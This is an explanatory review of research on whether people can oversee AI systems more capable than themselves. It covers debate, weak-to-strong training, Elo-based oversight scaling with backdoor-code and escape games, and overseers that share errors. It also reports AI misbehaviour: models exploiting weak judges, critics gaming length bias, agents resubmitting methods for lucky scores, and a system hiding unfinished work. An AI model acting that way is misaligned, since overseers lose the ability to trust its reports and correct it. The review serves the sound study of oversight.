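| A perfect judge of whom to trust | 94.0% |

When either the doctor or CORA was right, but not both, the doctors settled on the right answer 64% of the time. They needed 78% to match CORA's overall accuracy, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. Choosing correctly every time in these cases would have put them 6.5 points above CORA. The doctor and CORA were both wrong on 6.0% of the questions, compared with 3.7% if their errors had been independent.

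The cited passages helped doctors accept good advice but also seem to have made bad advice more convincing. When CORA was wrong and the doctor's initial answer was right, the doctor kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a passage supported CORA, so the passages may not have caused the difference.

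*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier randomised trial that found a wider gap. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

Working with AI may also make people worse at catching its mistakes. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, doctors working without it found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. Critics point out that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, so the doctors may not have lost any skill.

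### Stock orders and a data-science contest

People did improve on AI in an experiment on ordering stock for a shop. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants play a game in which ordering too much raises storage costs and ordering too little loses sales. A conventional algorithm suggested an order, a language model adjusted it, and in one version a person made the final decision. Profits, on a scale where higher is better, were:

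| Who made the final decision | Profit |
|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the conventional algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person giving occasional guidance | 0.464 |
| Person advised by the language model | 0.534 |

People helped most when the model got the situation wrong, for instance when it failed to detect that a delivery had been lost. They helped only when they decided each order, and those who could only give the model general guidance every four rounds did no better than the model alone. The model was only slightly better than people who used the conventional algorithm, so the result does not show that people could add much to an AI far more capable than they are.

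People also seem to have added something in a data-science contest in October 2025. The 29 human teams, which could use any AI tools, predicted such things as insurance fraud and the shelf life of food. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) later ran three AI agents on the same problems. All three used Claude Opus 4.7, which was released after the contest, and they would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th.

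But the teams had ten days and up to 100 attempts at each problem, while each agent had ten minutes per problem. Luo and colleagues also designed the problems so that knowledge of particular industries would help. The contest shows that skilled people with AI and plenty of time can beat an AI with far less time, but not how well the agents would have done with ten days, or how much the people contributed to their teams' success.

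### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest experiment on people working with AI concerns mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report results for about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

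Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were somewhat rarer with AI, though the difference could have been due to chance. Sánchez reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

This is strong evidence that AI improved the radiologists' work. But the trial doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on what AI would have done alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by AI. With equally few false alarms, AI alone could have detected 75% of cancers, in which case the radiologists added 5.5 percentage points, or 85%, in which case they lowered detection by 4.5 points.

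A British study did test AI alone, on 115,973 old mammograms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. The system also gave slightly more false alarms, flagging 5.7% of women without cancer against the reader's 4.8%. Both detection rates are lower than in Sweden, probably because the 39-month follow-up would include cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. This comparison doesn't show whether a reader who saw the AI's answer would beat the AI.

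Spanish researchers let AI clear about two-thirds of mammograms without a human reading them. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that screening then found 15% more cancers, but that nearly 15% more women were called back for further tests. The AI let radiologists spend their limited time on the images most likely to show cancer.

### When the job requires a person

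Some roles, like the widower's in the bereavement group, need a human even when an AI is more capable, because being human is part of the service. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but people still pay to watch Magnus Carlsen because they want to see what a person can do.

In some roles, being human is part of having the authority to decide. Voters choose a mayor to decide on their behalf, and a defendant with the right to a jury has a right to the judgement of other citizens. Even if a machine could predict a fairer verdict, it would have no right to deliver it. Sánchez makes a similar point about responsibility in medicine: an identified, licensed clinician is responsible for an unassisted diagnosis, whereas responsibility for an AI's output is spread among its developers, the organisations that deploy it and its users.

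People also have to decide what they want. Margondai and colleagues distinguish setting goals from checking whether someone has met them. A machine can surpass people at checking. It might also predict better than a couple which of two houses would make them happier, but the choice would still be theirs.

People can take these roles away, even though greater AI ability doesn't. Audiences may lose interest in human performers, and lawmakers can give machines authority that professionals used to hold. Some screening for diabetic eye disease is already done without a specialist checking the result. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 patients in which such a system met the targets agreed for US approval.

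Holding a role also doesn't guarantee a useful contribution. The law may require a doctor to sign every diagnosis, but the doctor might make the diagnoses worse by overruling the AI when it is right, or add nothing by signing whatever it produces.

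## How would people oversee an AI that is ahead of them in everything?

Much research on overseeing advanced AI makes the strong assumption that unaided human judgement is not better than the AI's in any domain. This includes judgements about the AI's own work, such as whether a program it wrote has a hidden flaw. The assumption still allows that people could do better with tools or with help from other AI systems.

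An AI with better judgement than any person would still need oversight, because it might not report its judgement honestly. For example, if training rewarded it for writing programs that looked finished, it could hand over an unfinished program even if it could tell better than anyone that the work was incomplete.

Under this assumption, people cannot oversee the AI by relying on their own answers being better. If a senior engineer and an honest AI disagree about whether a program works, the engineer is more likely to be wrong. Nor can people improve the results by handling the kinds of question they answer better than the AI, because there are none. Training by human ratings also becomes riskier, because raters are more likely to reward answers that only look right.

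A person can be worse than an AI at a task and still be good enough at it to check the AI's claims. If an AI reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, a person can confirm this with one multiplication, whereas finding the two factors by hand could take more than twenty divisions. The person's check can be correct even though the AI is also better at multiplying.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It is worse than a mathematician at almost everything else, and it can't produce a proof or identify which theorems are important. Yet in November 2026 such programs verified a proof that no person had understood.

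The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, in the form of about 17 million lines of code in the formal language Lean. A day later, people who work on Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had confirmed four things:

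1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

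Checking the proof did not require anyone to trust Claude. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on a plain export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them.

Checking the proof in Lean did not require anyone to follow the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and found no errors. But in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a draft guide to the proof that was 265 pages long on 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

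People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake, because no proof of a false statement would pass the checker. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof would pass.

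Such gaps are common. In October OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did. Another AI company, Axiom, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The formal statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not found anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

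Proof checkers help only when people can write down exactly what they want. A company could perhaps state formally that a program never sends customers' data to an outside address, but not that a business plan is wise. Researchers have developed other methods for such questions.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which is right. They hoped that a false claim would be easier to refute than to defend, so telling the truth would be the best way to win.

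Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge may need to read. One system, Alice, writes down every step of a long calculation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. Correct steps lead to a correct answer, so if Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong. If all her steps are correct, Bob has no error to point to.

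For a calculation with s simple steps, the judge needs to read at most this many bits:

log₂(s) + 3

For a calculation of about a million steps (2²⁰), this is 23 bits. Twenty identify the step Bob disputes, and the other three are the step's output and its two inputs. Doubling the calculation's length adds only one bit.

The human therefore needs to judge only a single disputed step, not the whole calculation. The proof assumes that the debaters are perfectly capable and really oppose each other, that the judge never errs, and that the question can be broken into such steps. Many important questions can't be broken down this way. Whether a new school policy is fair, for example, depends on many considerations at once, and a judge might find a misleading argument about them more persuasive than a sound one.

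Experiments with people give debate some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about subjects such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Each participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns a side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

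This is a real improvement, but random guessing would have given 50%. When several judges combined their answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In another version, participants read a debate on one question and answered a related one, and their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues count this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the increase was far from statistically significant.

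People who instead talked to a single AI adviser did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This comparison favors debate, because the researchers made the adviser argue for the false statement as often as for the true one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. An AI proposed its own solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct.

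The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, where judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. This suggests that a critic helps only if it recognises correct solutions better than the judge does and the judge checks its objections, though five pairs are too few to establish this. If it holds, an AI that is ahead of people in everything would meet the first condition, but a human judge would still have to check what it said. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, so checking need not take much of a person's time.

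Debate can also supply the reward during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution, accuracy stayed near its peak.

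Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when a perfect automatic checker gave the rewards. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge alone and the checker. The fact that accuracy held up as training continued matters more than the two extra points, because people who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

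The critic could write at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a word limit can stop a critic from explaining a complicated fault clearly.

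### Helping people evaluate answers

An AI assistant can also make a person better at judging. It might find the passage in a long report that contradicts the summary, so the person only has to compare two paragraphs. The person must still be able to tell whether the evidence or criticism is sound once the assistant has pointed it out.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that a critique of a critique is easier to judge than the critique itself. Suppose an AI drafts a long contract and a critic objects that clause 12 contradicts clause 30. If another critic replies that clause 30 applies only to employees, a person can check the reply by looking up one sentence. The paper reports that experiments with people and with AI supported the idea.

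But simple forms of help often fail. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people had help judging an AI system's answers, and neither found an overall advantage from it. In one, GPT-4 advised people on how to research its own claims.

What the assistant shows makes a difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people judge whether sentences written by AI were accurate, with various kinds of help from a fact-checking model. These results are for the sentences about which the model was least sure:

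| What people saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the model's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Quotations helped raters when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong, but adding the model's reasoning and verdict led raters to accept its mistakes. Once the raters had more practice, quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

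People were more accurate than the model on these sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that assistance works when the AI is better at everything. The evidence for that case is less encouraging. As Jain and colleagues note, an OpenAI model called CriticGPT was better than individual people at reviewing AI output, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Still, people may not need to be more accurate than an AI to oversee it, as long as their judgement is accurate enough to reveal whether it is reporting honestly.

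### Training a strong model on weak labels

Debate and assistance try to improve the human's judgement. Weak-to-strong training accepts poor judgement and tries to get a strong model to generalise beyond it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced an experiment at OpenAI in which a small model stands in for the human:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then let it label new examples, with some mistakes.
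2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct answers − small model)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and a copy of the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%, the result is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. A result of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor.

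The large model can do better because it may have learned the relevant distinction in earlier training. Imagine a short-sighted teacher who labels photographs of cats and dogs and guesses when a picture is blurred. A pupil who already recognises both animals can work out which distinction the teacher means and ignore the random mistakes. But if the teacher calls every fox a dog, the pupil may learn that too. The human's labels must therefore be right often enough, and their errors must not form a pattern that the model will copy.

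When GPT-4 learned from labels produced by a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment needs. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very familiar with human behaviour, which could make human errors easier for them to copy than a small model's errors.

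In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the basic weak-to-strong method breaks down when the data change between training and use, often leaving the strong model worse than its weak supervisors. Their remedy is to use several weak supervisors and learn during training which to rely on. It beat the alternatives by over 30% on such data.

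*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the highest score. On a test of chat preferences with two small models, methods people had tuned for a week recovered 0.23 of the gap, while a method found by AI agents recovered 0.97. That method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another of the agents' methods failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. A nearly perfect result on small models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on large ones.

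### What a 400-point gap means

All these methods should become harder to use as the AI gets further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how much harder by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI that tries to defeat it. They rate both sides with the Elo system, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

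p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the AI wins 50% of games, one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%, and one rated 800 points lower wins about 1%.

These ratings are for one particular game. To connect them to general ability, Engels and colleagues use a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They assume that skill at a game depends on general ability g in three stages:

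- Below some level g₁, the player is too weak to play properly, and skill stays at a constant low level.
- Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game.
- Above g₂, the player can't improve further, as in tic-tac-toe.

The same model can have different skills as overseer and as opponent, so a 400-point gap in general ability need not be a 400-point gap in the contest between them. Suppose an overseer with a general rating of 1,000 also rates 1,000 at finding hidden faults in programs, while a model with the same general rating rates only 800 at hiding them. If each extra point of general ability adds half a point of skill at hiding faults, an opponent with a general rating of 1,400 rates 1,000 at hiding them, and the overseer wins half the time. If each extra point adds two points, the opponent rates 1,600, and the overseer wins only 3% of the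 time.

Engels and colleagues also consider oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. If models of equal general ability are evenly matched in the game, bridging a 400-point gap in one stage works 9% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each stage works 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. But if the game favours the overseer by 400 points at equal ability, the chance of bridging the whole gap is 50% with one stage, 58% with two and 56% with three. Adding stages therefore helps only in games that favour the overseer, and adding too many lowers the chance of success.

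They applied this to four games played by language models. The last column gives the estimated chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability, with the best number of stages:

| Game | Overseer's task | As models become more capable | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
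| Backdoor Code | Find a malicious change hidden in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

The table doesn't show that debate solves the problem. Debate's result looks much better than the others, but a judge who chose at random would be right half the time, while random play would almost never win the other games.

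The percentages are also estimated from fitted lines rather than counted from games played across a 400-point gap. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers were more likely to write a malicious change that worked, but the working changes were no harder to detect. If that stayed true for stronger attackers, the estimate of 10.0% would be too pessimistic. On the other hand, the hidden changes were simpler than real attacks, and the models were only playing a part as instructed.

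The AI is equally far ahead in general ability in all four games, but how much that helps it depends on the game. So even a plan that assumes AI is ahead of people in everything has to consider each kind of oversight separately.

### If people are still ahead somewhere

Believing the assumption when it is false could lead an organisation to stop asking people for judgements that would have helped. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, the AI judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people judged 75.1% correctly. Anyone who saw only those two figures might have concluded that people had nothing to add.

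But the AI's confidence could be used to find where people would help. On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least sure, it was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing people the AI's quotations raised it to 91.3%, which meant nearly 30% fewer errors than the AI made alone.

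The assumption can also lead people to measure the wrong thing. If they expect AI to overtake them in everything at about the same time, one overall score seems enough for deciding when to strengthen oversight. Suppose a company plans to strengthen it when an AI system's average score across ten abilities passes the human level of 60. The system scores 50 on nine of them and 95 on breaking into computers. Its average is 54.5, so the company does nothing, although the system is already far better than people at something dangerous.

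In the Elo model, an overall rating can mislead in the same way. An overseer with the same general rating as an AI will win only 9% of the time if the AI's skill at hiding faults in programs is 400 points above the overseer's skill at finding them. People could detect this problem by setting a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, but not by setting one for general ability.

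## How does oversight change if the AI's lead is uneven?

Overseers can put the strictest safeguards where an AI system is strongest and focus human review on questions that people still judge better. Both require an accurate, recent profile of the system's capabilities, because a single overall score doesn't identify those areas. An error in the profile can be dangerous.

### Thresholds and safeguards for each domain

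A domain threshold is a promise to take a specific action if a model has a specific ability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon unless it has safeguards that block such help. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

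A model meets this threshold if a beginner could do much more harm with it than without it, so a model that is well behind the best biologists might still qualify. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would give beginners meaningful help.

Safeguards can differ by user as well as by domain. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A vaccine laboratory may therefore get help that isn't available to the general public, but somebody who wants a letter translated can use Fable.

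Such safeguards limit what users can get from a model but leave its underlying abilities intact. If the safeguards fail, users can access the full ability, so a company needs to measure it with the safeguards off. OpenAI did this when it tested how well GPT-6 Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks.

### High peaks over a weak floor

Morris and colleagues, who devised the jaggedness index, argue that unevenness can make a system either more dangerous or less.

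A system may be superhuman in one narrow area but lack the common sense to work safely. This has been called the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. Suppose a hospital asks a system that is brilliant at programming to reduce its storage costs, and the system deletes ten years of old scans because it doesn't realise that doctors still compare new scans with them. A worse programmer might have done less damage, and a system with better judgement would have asked before deleting the scans.

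A system with large gaps in its abilities may need people's help to carry out a long plan, which gives them a chance to notice what it is doing. Suppose a harmful plan needs five skills, and the system succeeds 99% of the time at four of them and 5% of the time at the fifth. The plan then succeeds about 5% of the time. If the success rate on the fifth skill rises to 90%, the plan succeeds about 86% of the time, although the average success rate across the five skills rises only from 80% to 97%.

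A gap in an AI system's abilities may protect people from the system acting alone, but it gives much less protection, and perhaps none, against someone who misuses it. A chatbot that writes perfect scam letters but can't open a bank account is little threat on its own, but a fraudster with an account needs only the letters. Another AI system could also supply the missing skill.

Morris and colleagues say developers' safety frameworks focus on peaks, such as skill at cyberattacks, and recommend tracking the capability floor as well. They expect a rising floor to make dangerous peaks more likely and to help a system combine its skills in complex plans. In the five-skill example, a company that watched only the four strong skills would see no change while the plan became 18 times as likely to succeed.

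The jaggedness index can also fall when an AI's weakest abilities improve, so a smoother profile is not necessarily safer. Morris and colleagues do not settle how strongly jaggedness is related to real harm, and they call for research on it.

### Sending people the questions they judge better

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues improved on the AI's accuracy by giving people the sentences where its confidence was lowest. They had the AI check each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. People judged the sentences where that share was 62% or less. Jain and colleagues chose this cut-off because it worked well on the same sentences, so the measured gain may be slightly too high, but a range of other cut-offs also gave better accuracy than the AI alone.

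Two later projects tried the idea on more varied tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions about science, long documents and deception, among other things. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, concentrated on tasks that overseers might really do, such as spotting an unsafe plan by an AI agent. In each project, several people answered every question and the most common answer counted:

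| Study | People alone | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | On average, 0.3 points below the better of the two |

In the third study, people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect judge of whom to trust would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the potential gain would be smaller on many other tasks. But even on these tasks, none of the methods they tried could reliably find the questions on which people were right.

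The methods mostly relied on the AI's confidence, which was a poor guide. A useful confidence score should be higher for a question the AI answered correctly than for one it got wrong. For the two models that Shi and colleagues tested, it was higher in 73% and 68% of such pairs, while chance would give 50%. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right.

Help from the AI seems to have made people less useful as a check on its mistakes. On questions that one model got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, but people who saw three answers suggested by the AI were right 20.6% of the time. People who saw the suggestions did better than those working alone on questions the model got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the loss. On one set of unsafe plans, people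 were accurate 89.7% of the time without this kind of help and 81.2% with it. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not set up these comparisons to prove cause and effect.

One suggestion is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. The results also imply that an organisation should test each kind of question separately before assigning it to people. Asking for human judgement when the AI is uncertain worked for fact-checking, but not in general.

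### AI overseers that make the same mistakes

People are slow and expensive, so companies often use one AI model to check another. This helps only if the second model notices what the first one missed. In the study by Shi and colleagues, errors had a correlation of 0.60 between two AI models and 0.41 between people and a model. People were therefore more useful than a second model as a second opinion, even though they were slightly less accurate overall.

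Two accurate models will agree most of the time even if they have nothing in common, so a measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so we expect their results to match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model gave each answer.

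Researchers sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI overseers will share more blind spots with the systems they check just as those systems become too capable for people to check unaided.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of many others and found that every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after accounting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a model from Meta 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Meta model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

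These models are now old, but more recent studies show the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But a majority vote among all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

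One possible remedy is to take the overseer from a different developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 models from five families, reading their judgements from their internal activity as well as from their answers. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

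The share changes so little because it depends on how often each model is wrong as well as the correlation. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and with a correlation of 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model's error rate falls to 15%, both accept only 6.8%. A more accurate overseer can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

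Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model pairs of claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, they look the same as two models that are right. The method therefore gives only a minimum for shared errors, which can be close to zero for models trained to be consistent, however many errors they share.

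Tests can make an AI overseer look better than it is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to look for mistakes in 237 physics solutions written by AI. They scored each model by averaging the share of faulty solutions it caught and the share of sound ones it passed. Giving the models the correct final answer raised this score from 63.7% to 79.6%. The models became much better at catching solutions with a wrong final answer, but showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the solutions with wrong answers.

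In real use, an overseer often has no answer key, so a test that supplies one measures the wrong ability. The overseer's own strengths and weaknesses matter as much as those of the system it checks. If both are weak at the same thing, adding the overseer may make people more confident in the system without making it safer.

### Handing alignment research to AI

AI might also do the research that makes oversight and alignment work. How much of that research people can hand over depends on which parts AI does well, and the two best recent measurements of this give opposite results.

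In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The failures included deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour, and submit it for scoring.

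Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

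The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

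Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so running many attempts is a real advantage. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

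In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The result is encouraging for plans in which each model helps align a stronger one, but the score covers only the same ten failures.

People had already done an important part of the work by identifying the failures and building most of the tests. If a new kind of failure has no benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Even with good benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

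The other measurement concerns deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and had experienced researchers score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

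By their estimate, another experienced researcher would prefer the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten points in either direction, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reports that two other newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. That same month, GPT-6.2 Astra was the most reliable model on Humanity's First Exam.

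TASTE favours people in one respect, because its right answers are human preferences, so a model that disagreed with them for a good reason would lose marks. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time, and the benchmark keeps the cases they were most confident about. Nobody has carried out all the proposed projects to see which would succeed.

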